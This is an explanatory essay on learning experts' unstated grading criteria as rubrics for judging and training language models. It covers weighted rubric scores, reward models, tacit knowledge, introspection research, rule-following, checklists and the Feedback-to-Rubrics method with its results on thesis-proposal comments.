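# Learning experts' unstated preferences from documents, and the limits of learned rubrics

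## What is a rubric, and what does it mean to learn one from documents?

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria, in ordinary language, by which someone judges a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and AI developers have recently adopted them to score what language models write and to train the models. Often an expert writes the list. For a learned rubric, a language model instead infers the criteria from evidence of how the expert judges, such as comments on drafts, corrections, finished texts and choices between versions. The method is attractive because many experts apply standards they cannot fully state, and because those standards change with the field, the audience and the organisation.

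Suppose a university supervisor has spent ten years commenting on proposals for bachelor's theses, and the department asks for the rules behind those comments to help new staff. The supervisor writes half a page telling students to be clear, be realistic, cite their sources and keep the question small. These rules are uncontroversial, but they help the new staff very little, since they would have written the same ones themselves and still don't know how small a question should be. The old proposals contain thousands of the supervisor's margin comments, each a reaction to a particular sentence. A language model could read them all and try to write the more specific rules that the supervisor couldn't put into words.

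Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) used a real folder like this in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, with about 190 comments by one reviewer on twelve thesis proposals. The reviewer wrote "Citation needed!" beside a claim about surgeons and augmented-reality headsets. Another comment, on a plan that called for 50 healthcare professionals and 50 education professionals, began "Why 50?" and doubted that a bachelor's student could find so many willing people. The reviewer also thought a sub-question about holographic assistants and creativity was broad enough to fill a thesis by itself. The material comes from a bachelor's course in computer science. Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) released the students' drafts with the comments, revisions and grades in *Exposía*.

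### From criteria to a score

A criterion is one item of a rubric. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the rubric to educational measurement and require its criteria to be expressed in words, organised in some way, distinct from one another, and checkable by different evaluators who reach the same answer. The supervisor's "be clear" meets the first condition but fails the last. "Every claim about existing studies has a source" does much better, and a note on when it applies would improve it further, such as "general opening remarks need no source".

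Criteria also differ in how much they cover. A grader can give the whole proposal one mark, mark its methodology from 0 to 2, or answer a yes-or-no question about a single feature. Chen and colleagues call these holistic, analytic and atomic. They treat the holistic mark more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a rubric itself, because it doesn't divide the judgement into parts.

To turn the list into a number, most systems add up the criteria, giving some more weight than others. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score as

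r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the task (the assignment to write a proposal), y is the piece of work (one student's proposal), cₖ is the k-th criterion, s is y's score on that criterion, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. In the simplest case, s is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels criteria as essential, important or optional and gives them weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The following example uses those weights to score two imaginary proposals on three of the supervisor's criteria.

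| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research question is narrow enough for a bachelor's thesis | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every claim about existing studies has a source | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| The tone is neutral, without marketing words | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Gunjal and colleagues then divide by the total weight, here 2.0, so that scores remain comparable between rubrics of different lengths. Proposal A ends at 0.65 and proposal B at 0.50. Both meet two of the three criteria, so A scores higher only because of the weights, and a supervisor who cared more about sources than about scope would rank B first. This matters for learning a rubric because marginal comments rarely include weights. "Citation needed!" shows that the reviewer wants a source, but not how much a missing one should lower the score.

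In these systems, a model judge decides whether work meets a criterion, such as whether a research question is narrow enough. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, with or without a rubric. It can score each criterion separately, with a fixed weighted sum combining the scores, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods while training a small model on medical and scientific questions. The overall mark gave stronger results, and they found the weighted sum more brittle but easier to interpret.

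Different judges can give the same draft different scores under the same criterion. One of the 36 criteria in the *Exposía* course awards up to 2 points for a clear research question. On a draft proposal about cancer research, an instructor commented: "The goals remain broad; the main research question is not clearly stated." One instructor gave the draft 1 point and another gave it 0. Zyska and colleagues also tried language models as judges. GPT 5.2 gave the draft 0, Claude Opus gave it 1, and Llama 3.3 gave it the full 2 and described the question as clearly formulated.

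The effect seen in this single draft also appears at scale. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed list of principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the list and picked the better of two answers. In the other, each principle counted as one vote, and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on about 73% of comparisons, where random choices would agree on 50%. A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, so whatever applies the list has to decide. The 0.65 for proposal A therefore depends on both the rubric and the judge.

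### One rubric for a field, or one for each task

The supervisor's criteria are meant for proposals on any subject, as are the 36 criteria in *Exposía*. Zyska and colleagues drew those 36 from 18 guidance documents, mostly from large German and Austrian universities, and from instructors' experience with more than 100 earlier proposals. They apply the same list to a thesis on holographic assistants and to one on AI in healthcare. At the other extreme, Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer for each question and had it write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for that question alone. Such a rubric for the proposal on holographic assistants might include an item on whether the student explains how to measure creativity. Shan and Shao place both kinds of rubric on one scale, based on whether the writer of the criteria knew nothing about the task in advance, knew the field, or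 knew the exact request.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared the two ends of this scale, training some models with one generic list for all questions and others with a rubric for each question. The models trained with the generic list did worse, which they attributed to generic criteria missing what a particular question demands. This is only limited evidence against the supervisor's project, because the comparison did not include a rubric that a model had distilled from ten years of comments on one kind of document. Such a rubric falls somewhere in the middle of the scale. The generic list contained items such as conciseness and correctness, all weighted equally, and was close to the half page that the supervisor wrote in an afternoon.

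### Preference pairs and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that became widely known with ChatGPT, teaches a model what people like without using explicit criteria. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a method for problems that are hard to specify and divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the first model's answers, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

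Rubrics are usually learned from preference pairs, each consisting of two versions of a piece of work and a record of which one somebody preferred. A person who could not write or describe the ideal answer can often pick the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. Somebody asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. It was more up to date, longer and more cautious than the first, and the pair does not record which of these differences led the person to choose it.

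A reward model gives each piece of work a single score and states no reasons. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If two proposals have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring proposal about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a score.

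The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every proposal's score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. The rubric's score of 0.65, however, means that proposal A met criteria carrying 65% of the total weight, and anyone can look up which criterion it missed.

The two methods are otherwise similar. Both score a piece of work, and both can predict which of two versions a person will prefer. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) treats the rubric's text as the adjustable part of a preference model, in place of the neural weights in a reward model. Learning then means changing sentences instead of numbers, and the supervisor can read and correct the result.

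### What the documents record

The supervisor's folder could hold four kinds of evidence, each of which captures something different.

- Inline comments, remarks attached to particular passages of a draft, record what caught the expert's attention and what the expert thought worth telling the writer.
- Edits record the distance between a draft and a version that the expert would accept.
- Finished texts by experts record what good work looks like when the expert does it, without the versions that the expert considered and threw away.
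- Choices between versions record a decision and, as Clifford and colleagues stress, leave out the rationale.

None of these is a clean sample of the expert's standards. Even edits, which look the most direct, can mislead. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI system drafted part of the clinical note and a clinician could revise it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the system's inputs did not support. The clinician may have seen a new laboratory result or remembered a conversation that nobody wrote down. Other edits reflected personal taste, such as using bullet points instead of prose. A model that treated every edit as a correction would learn to invent laboratory results. Similarly, the supervisor might delete a sentence about equipment from a proposal because they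 know the machine is broken.

Finished texts have the opposite weakness, since they come with nothing to compare them to. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, remove a section from a published paper, have a language model write a replacement, and look for rubrics that score the original higher. This assumes that the expert's version is better, which is plausible for carefully selected papers but less so for papers in general. Choices already come with both versions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, derive criteria from them by having a model describe, with quoted evidence, how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one.

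Learning a rubric from such documents means finding rules that also cover proposals nobody has written yet. A summary of "Why 50?" would report that the reviewer objected to a sample of 50 and 50, but several rules fit that comment. The reviewer may want students to justify their sample size, may want a plan that one student can finish in a few months, or may simply dislike large interview studies. If a student next year proposes an easy-to-run online survey of 50 people and gives no reason for the number, only the first rule predicts a comment. Held-out prediction tests a rubric on cases like this. The researcher keeps some proposals out of the learning, then checks whether a model with the rubric can anticipate what the supervisor wrote on them.

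### Three open questions

Experts' criteria are hard to write down completely. The *Exposía* instructors had 36 written criteria with guidelines, and sessions to discuss difficult cases, but some of their judgement evidently remained unwritten. When a second instructor graded the same drafts, agreement averaged only 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Zyska and colleagues warn that this figure exaggerates the disagreement, because on several criteria more than nine in ten proposals get the same mark. A measure that gives credit for near misses, and is less affected by that problem, came out at 0.79. It was lowest for methodology, at 0.62.

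The supervisor's folder shows which sentences drew a remark, but not whether the others were good, merely tolerable, or left unmarked because the supervisor was tired or rushed. Two different rubrics may predict the same comments equally well but produce different judgments of an unusual thesis.

The department might not need the rubric at all. It could collect the supervisor's choices between proposals, train a reward model on them, and give the new staff a program that scores proposals. Before spending months on the folder, the department would want to know whether the model would predict the supervisor's choices better than the rubric would, how many choices it would take to train, and how students would change their proposals once they could see the score.

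## Why can experts not simply write down what they want?

The easiest way to get the supervisor's criteria is to ask for them. The department asked and got half a page. AI researchers had the same experience on a much larger scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that reason with rules elicited from human specialists.

MYCIN, an early expert system at Stanford, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its builders went through cases with physicians and turned what they heard into several hundred if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale that ends at 1) that it is a streptococcus. The rules worked well. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979), eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had written them.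 The specialists found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, slightly more often than those of any Stanford faculty member in the comparison.

Experts can state a good deal of what they know, but drawing it out of them was slow. The physicians' first version of a rule often lacked conditions that became apparent only when the program got a case wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, saw this as the bottleneck of the whole field, and it became known as the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". Randall Davis, also at Stanford, tried to ease the problem with TEIRESIAS, a program that showed a physician the chain of rules behind a wrong diagnosis so that the physician could supply the missing rule.

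Using a language model to read ten years of margin comments is a new way to attack the same bottleneck. How well this can work depends on why experts' own accounts fall short, and there are several distinct reasons.

### Skill that outruns words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension* on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the example of picking out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can show them X-rays, but each student has to discover the pattern alone, and afterwards can't explain it either.

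Polanyi argues that when we recognise something, we attend *from* many clues *to* the thing they add up to. The supervisor reads a sample size, a vague verb and an optimistic timetable, and thinks that this student will not finish. If a colleague asks for the clues, the supervisor has to look at them directly, and Polanyi thinks this makes them lose their meaning, much as a pianist who concentrates on the fingers can seize up. Other clues, such as the contractions of the eye muscles, never reach awareness.

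In one of Polanyi's examples, a cyclist who is tipping over must stay upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from this formula, but an engineer could program something like it into a machine. The cyclist's inability to state the rule, or to use it once someone else has stated it, doesn't show that the rule can't be put into words. This matters for learned rubrics because the supervisor doesn't have to write the rubric. It is enough for a language model to find words that another model can apply.

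In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in the life of a group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that people can in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but cannot do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

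Relational knowledge stays unsaid for mundane reasons. Sometimes people keep secrets, and sometimes the expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and now thinks that much of what they could learn only through contact with other builders was of this kind. The supervisor's "Why 50?" looks similar, because it had probably never occurred to the supervisor that anyone needed to be told how hard it is for a bachelor's student to recruit fifty healthcare professionals. Margin comments are excellent evidence of such knowledge because a student's mistake brings it to the expert's mind.

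Collins's example of collective knowledge is the master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable, since that depends on what the people who eat the bread accept. "Narrow enough for a bachelor's thesis" seems closer to this kind of knowledge. A model could infer from the comments what the department accepted as narrow enough over ten years. If the department then changes its standard, one of its members will have to notice and change the rubric. The supervisor may not be able to tell which kind of knowledge is missing from the half page because, as Collins points out, the three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who has them.

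### Reasons that people make up

The half page may also be wrong about what influences the supervisor's judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgements and give plausible reasons instead. In one experiment, they gave 152 psychology students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full scene. Others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The students rated the scene's emotional impact, then were shown both descriptions and asked how each had affected that impact, or would have affected it.

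Cutting the descriptions made no detectable difference to the average ratings, which differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same general theory of what moves readers rather than observing their own reactions. If the supervisor's half page ("be clear, be realistic, cite your sources") also came from a shared theory, in this case of good proposals, that would explain why the new staff could have written it themselves.

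In the paper's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the position was a psychological cause of the decision process, not the process itself, so failing to report it shows little about introspection. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the department much. If the supervisor is harsher on the last proposal of the evening, the supervisor's own account will leave that out, but the comments will reflect it, and a model could mistake it for a standard.

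Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the students may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. They also didn't claim that people could never be accurate about such things.

More recent evidence is more favorable to experts' ability to describe what they want. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes, including size and nearby traffic, and then report how much weight they had given each one. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's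 choices and earned money for accuracy, were worse at guessing the weights than the participant was. For this kind of decision, asking people for their weights was more accurate than having someone else infer them from the choices, at least when the observer was an unaided human and not a statistical model.

However, the researchers supplied the nine attributes. The supervisor has to think of the attributes first, which may well be the harder part. If so, it would make sense to have a model draft the list from the comments and then ask the supervisor for the missing weights. But only 40% of the participants seemed to add up weighted attributes, as most rubrics do. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute, and people were much less accurate about which shortcut they had used than about their weights.

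### Rules that need judgement to apply

Suppose the supervisor overcomes these problems and writes a true and specific criterion: one student must be able to answer the research question in three months. A new colleague asks what counts as an answer. The supervisor adds a sentence to explain, and the colleague asks about a word in that sentence. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule suggest that such questions could go on forever.

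The best-known version of the argument is Saul Kripke's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. In it, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits both. Appealing to a general rule the person had in mind doesn't settle which one they meant, because the rule also consists of words or symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. The same problem applies to any further rule for interpreting the first.

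Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, and philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. For rubrics, it is enough to conclude that the text of a criterion doesn't settle how to apply it, so people who apply it the same way must share something besides the text. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes this point about law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, where he argues that general rules can govern a large society only because its members largely share an ability to recognise what falls under them. Language models share this ability imperfectly. For example, three of them disagreed about a single *Exposía* draft. A longer criterion might have brought their judgements closer, but so might a few marked examples, which work on the shared ability directly.

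Exceptions cause a related difficulty. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces the history of Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart argued in 1958 that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and an uncertain edge. Lon Fuller replied that the wording alone doesn't settle even the clear cases. He imagined veterans who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule presumably weren't thinking of monuments.

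The supervisor's criterion that every claim about existing studies needs a source also has exceptions. Besides general opening remarks, it may have to exempt claims the whole field takes for granted, or claims about a study the student cited two sentences earlier. These exceptions come from the purpose of citing sources, and the supervisor cannot list them all in advance because nobody knows what students will write.

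Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to think legal rules must stay open to new exceptions. If Schauer is right, open-endedness is at least partly a choice. The department could enforce the citation rule exactly as written, accepting a few silly results each year in exchange for a rule that everybody applies alike.

### Criteria that form during the judging

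The supervisor may not have had standards all along, although the discussion so far has assumed so. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine software practitioners as they built automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out named entities, such as brands, from tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and looked for automatic checks that matched the grades.

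The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, wondering what to do about hashtags.

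Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research on instructors who revise their rubrics as they mark. They also doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, because the criteria were changing in response to the model's outputs. But nine people are limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers had also supplied the task, so the participants had no history with it and were unlikely to have arrived with finished standards. A supervisor who has spent ten years reading proposals would probably change their criteria more slowly.

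A later paper, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found similar changes in the criteria of domain experts and lay users. Some themes became rarer in their criteria after they saw outputs, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models also fitted their criteria to the outputs they were given. The paper therefore leaves open whether this is genuine drift or something more like overfitting, in which the criteria come to describe a handful of examples rather than the person's standards.

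By 2026, designers were making use of the phenomenon. In *iRULER* (2026), people applied their own rubrics to writing samples, found logical flaws in the rubrics, and rewrote the descriptions of each level. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) tested Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the material and then lets the user correct them. Users made only a few changes at this stage. One added the patient's age alongside an existing criterion for blood loss, after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. Another, reading essays, added a criterion for the opening hook. Once users had checked the list, they treated it as a fixed basis for the rest of their work.

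It seems to me that the word "drift" covers two things here that a rubric learner should treat differently.

The case in Attune only brought to mind something that was already true, that blood loss is more dangerous for children. By contrast, relaxing the requirement from "all" proper nouns to "most" lowered the standard to what the model could deliver. A rubric should include what experts remember when they see a case, but it is much less clear that it should accept shortcomings they have merely got used to.

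### What checklists manage to write down

Written standards can still work despite these difficulties. In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because the crew had not released a lock on its control surfaces. The army's pilots responded with a checklist, and pilots have used checklists ever since. Surgeons followed much later. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

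Surgical checklists don't always improve outcomes. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found no significant change in deaths or complications after 101 hospitals adopted them. One possible reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. But even someone who doubts the size of the benefit would have to grant that experts wrote down something useful that other people could follow.

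Most items on the surgical checklist are tasks like confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. Surgeons have no trouble describing these tasks but sometimes forget to do them, and two people in the room can agree on whether they were done. The list doesn't explain how to operate. It has the surgeon tell the team about any critical or unexpected steps before the first incision, which makes time for expert judgement without trying to spell it out. The supervisor's rule about sources could easily go on a checklist. A checklist could also remind the reader to consider the scope of the research question, but the reader would still have to know what is too broad.

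### Six tasks at a hedge fund

How much of an expert's judgement can written instructions carry, then? Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, offer some unusually direct numbers. They work at the hedge fund Bridgewater and ran the study with Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells a service for training models. They wanted to automate the sorting of documents that investors do all day, and tested models on six tasks:

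- deciding whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- telling repeated boilerplate from documents that also contain new analysis, and finding the last page of the new analysis
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
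- finding where it begins in an email

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. For example, they consider an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant to US markets but one about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant, although both mix geopolitics with finance.

The researchers first gave leading models a prompt that only stated each task. Then Bridgewater's experts wrote proper instructions. Accuracy here is the percentage of documents on which the model matched the investors' labels, averaged over the six tasks.

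| Model | Bare prompt | Expert-written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Automatic prompt optimisation, in which software searches for better wording, brought no further improvement. All five models stayed below 80%, the level at which the investors would trust a system in their daily work.

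The team then trained its own model, starting from the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Investors' time is expensive, so the team first bought document labels from non-experts, but many of these were wrong. To find the errors, the researchers trained a model on the faulty labels and ran it on the same documents. Where the model's output differed from the label, either the document was hard or the label was wrong, so they sent only those documents to the investors. This is a clever way to save money, but it would miss any mistake that the non-experts made so consistently that the model learned it too.

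Bridgewater reports that the tuned model was 84.7% accurate on documents kept out of the training, compared with 78.2% for the best of the other models. That is about 30% fewer errors, at roughly a fourteenth of the running cost. The Decoder notes that both companies have an interest in selling their product. The authors built the model they were reporting on, using a training service that one of the companies sells.

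Su and colleagues explain the plateau much as Polanyi might have. They argue that a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words, and that the judgements that matter most are often the hardest to articulate. Their results also support a more optimistic reading. For GPT 5.5, written instructions raised accuracy by almost 30 points, and the tuned model added another 6.5. By that measure, what the investors put into words accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement from a bare prompt to the best result.

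It is also unclear whether the remaining 6.5 points reflect anything the investors couldn't put into words. One improvement to the prompt came from sorting articles into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market debut is financially relevant, but it doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. The investors could explain this once somebody had thought of the extra category. It looks like one of Collins's mismatched saliences, and there may have been others. Three of the six tasks also depend on what counts as boilerplate, which sounds more like a house convention that needs a careful definition than an investor's taste.

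The failure of automatic optimisation is some evidence for the pessimistic reading, but Bridgewater doesn't name the methods or describe how thoroughly the team tried them. These details matter because the team's first, standard training recipe also ended below 80%. The team got past that point by changing the recipe. For example, alternating between tasks from one batch of documents to the next improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each batch. The first plateau therefore wasn't proof that the labels lacked the necessary information, and the plateau in prompting may likewise reflect the methods tried rather than a limit on what prompts can express.

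The report also gives no figure for how often two investors agree. If they agree on only about 85% of documents, the tuned model has already reached the practical limit on accuracy, and part of what it learned may be the habits of particular labellers.

A fairer test would have a language model infer the investors' criteria from their labels and write them down, then give those criteria to GPT 5.5 with new documents. If accuracy rose to around 85%, the criteria could be put into words and the investors had not done so. If accuracy stayed at 78% after many serious attempts, there would be a much stronger case that part of the investors' judgement can't be put into words.

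## How is a rubric learned from experts' comments on drafts?

Predicting a reviewer's comments can help write a rubric as well as test one. Yoshida and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI use predictions this way in their method, Feedback-to-Rubrics. A model drafts a rubric, uses it to predict comments the reviewer has already made, and revises it where the predictions are wrong.

### What goes into a criterion

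Each example consists of a draft, a passage quoted from it, and the comment on that passage. The researchers split the twelve thesis proposals into seven for learning the rubric (118 comments), two for choosing between versions of it (31 comments), and three for the final test (43 comments). All the comments on one proposal stay in the same group, so the test proposals are new to the model.

A criterion in this method has four parts:

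- the conditions under which the reviewer comments
- the concern to raise, and how specific to be about it
- the boundaries that separate the criterion from similar ones
- examples, each pairing a passage with the reviewer's comment on it

The learned criterion about sources has all four parts. It applies when a specific claim, a statistic or a mention of existing studies has no source, and the comment should point out the missing reference. It does not apply to general introductory statements. Its example pairs the comment "Citation needed!" with the sentence about surgeons and headsets. Of these parts, the supervisor's half page contained only the concern, "cite your sources".

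Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in the main experiments, writes the first rubric, R₀, after reading the seven proposals and their comments. The researchers instruct it to avoid broad criteria such as "lack of depth" and to describe problems that a reader could locate in a particular sentence or claim. They also ask it to work out why the reviewer raised each concern rather than another that would also have fit the passage. The model must imitate the reviewer rather than improve on them, so the rubric should omit any fault that the reviewer always overlooks.

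### One comment through one round

In round t, a model G receives a draft d, a quoted passage q and the current rubric Rₜ. It writes a comment m′ of at most three sentences and lists the criteria K that it used:

(m′, K) = G(d, q, Rₜ)

A model judge J compares this with the reviewer's real comment m. It returns a score s from 0 to 10 and an explanation e:

(s, e) = J(d, q, m, m′)

To score well, the predicted comment has to raise the same concern as the expert's, at the same level of detail, without adding unrelated criticism. It doesn't have to use the same words.

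One student's proposal on holographic assistants summarized several earlier papers one by one. The reviewer commented that a section on existing research should combine the literature to "tell a story" and discuss its strengths and weaknesses. The first rubric had no criterion for this. The closest one concerned theories that a student names but doesn't explain.

Suppose the model cites that criterion and writes, "Please explain these systems in more detail and say how they relate to your project." The judge might give this a 3, on the grounds that it asks for more description where the reviewer wanted comparison. (This prediction and its score are invented. The reviewer's comment and the criteria are real.)

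A further model call revises the rubric. For each training comment, it receives one record containing the passage, both comments, the score, the explanation and the cited criteria, along with the results of up to three earlier rounds. Here the record shows that the model applied the criterion about theories to a passage about literature. The revising model can narrow that criterion, and can add a new one if no existing criterion covers the concern. The researchers tell it to try sharpening the boundaries between criteria before adding a new one, and to merge criteria only when they are near-duplicates. The refined rubric contains a new criterion for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and its only example is this comment.

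The first rubric quotes the comment "Why 50?" as an example, so a model that has to predict that comment can copy it. This makes scores on the training comments somewhat too high. To avoid this problem, the researchers run ten rounds and keep the rubric that best predicts comments on the validation proposals, which the revising model never sees. For the thesis proposals, however, that choice is based on only 31 comments.

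### From five criteria to nine

In the example that Yoshida and colleagues publish, refinement broadened all five of the original criteria and added four.

| Subject | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Claims, statistics or existing studies without a reference | Also frameworks without a reference |
| Tone | Informal, dramatic or promotional language | Also conversational language |
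| Research question | Too broad or imprecise for a bachelor's thesis | Also several questions with no common focus |
| Theory | Named but not explained or connected to the project | Also basic concepts, such as machine learning |
| Method | Lacks concrete details | Also lacks feasibility or a link to the research question |
| Structure | – | Content in the wrong section |
| Wording | – | Unclear, repetitive or ungrammatical |
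| Literature | – | Lists papers without comparing them |
| Praise | – | A well-described limitation, helpful footnotes and similar strengths |

The methods criterion now covers both why the student chose a particular number of participants and whether the plan is feasible, which were two of the possible explanations for "Why 50?" A model using the rubric would therefore question the number of participants in an easy online survey of 50 people, even if the reviewer would not have minded.

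The rubric's weights also don't show how much each criterion matters. The researchers allow each criterion between −10 and 10 points, but in this example every fault subtracts 1 point and the praise item adds 1. A missing source counts as much as a research question that nobody could answer in a bachelor's thesis.

Much of the learned rubric's content was already written down. Zyska and colleagues wrote 36 criteria for the course, which cover whether the research question is realistic for a bachelor's thesis, whether the theory connects to the topic, whether the student explains weaknesses in earlier research, and whether the method is detailed enough. Instructors and students had this list before they commented on the drafts, so the model may have largely recovered a written rubric from the comments of someone who was using it.

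The criterion about tone is more interesting because it is the kind of standard a department would hope to find in the folder. The course list mentions linguistic errors and clarity but not promotional or informal language. The template that students received even encourages them to open with a "hook", which may be shocking or personal. One student wrote in the first person, and the reviewer commented that this was "to me a bit too much storytelling and informal". A student who followed the template could easily violate this preference without knowing about it.

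### Did the rubric improve the predictions?

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. The scores below are averages over five runs. "Similar comments" means the model received three past comments as examples instead of a rubric.

| Task | No rubric | Similar comments | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Learners' essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
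| Medical chat | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Biology | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry | 1.76 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.18 | 4.76 | 7.13 | 7.43 |
| Education | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.96 | 3.95 |
| Health | 1.82 | 2.75 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| Materials | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Average | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

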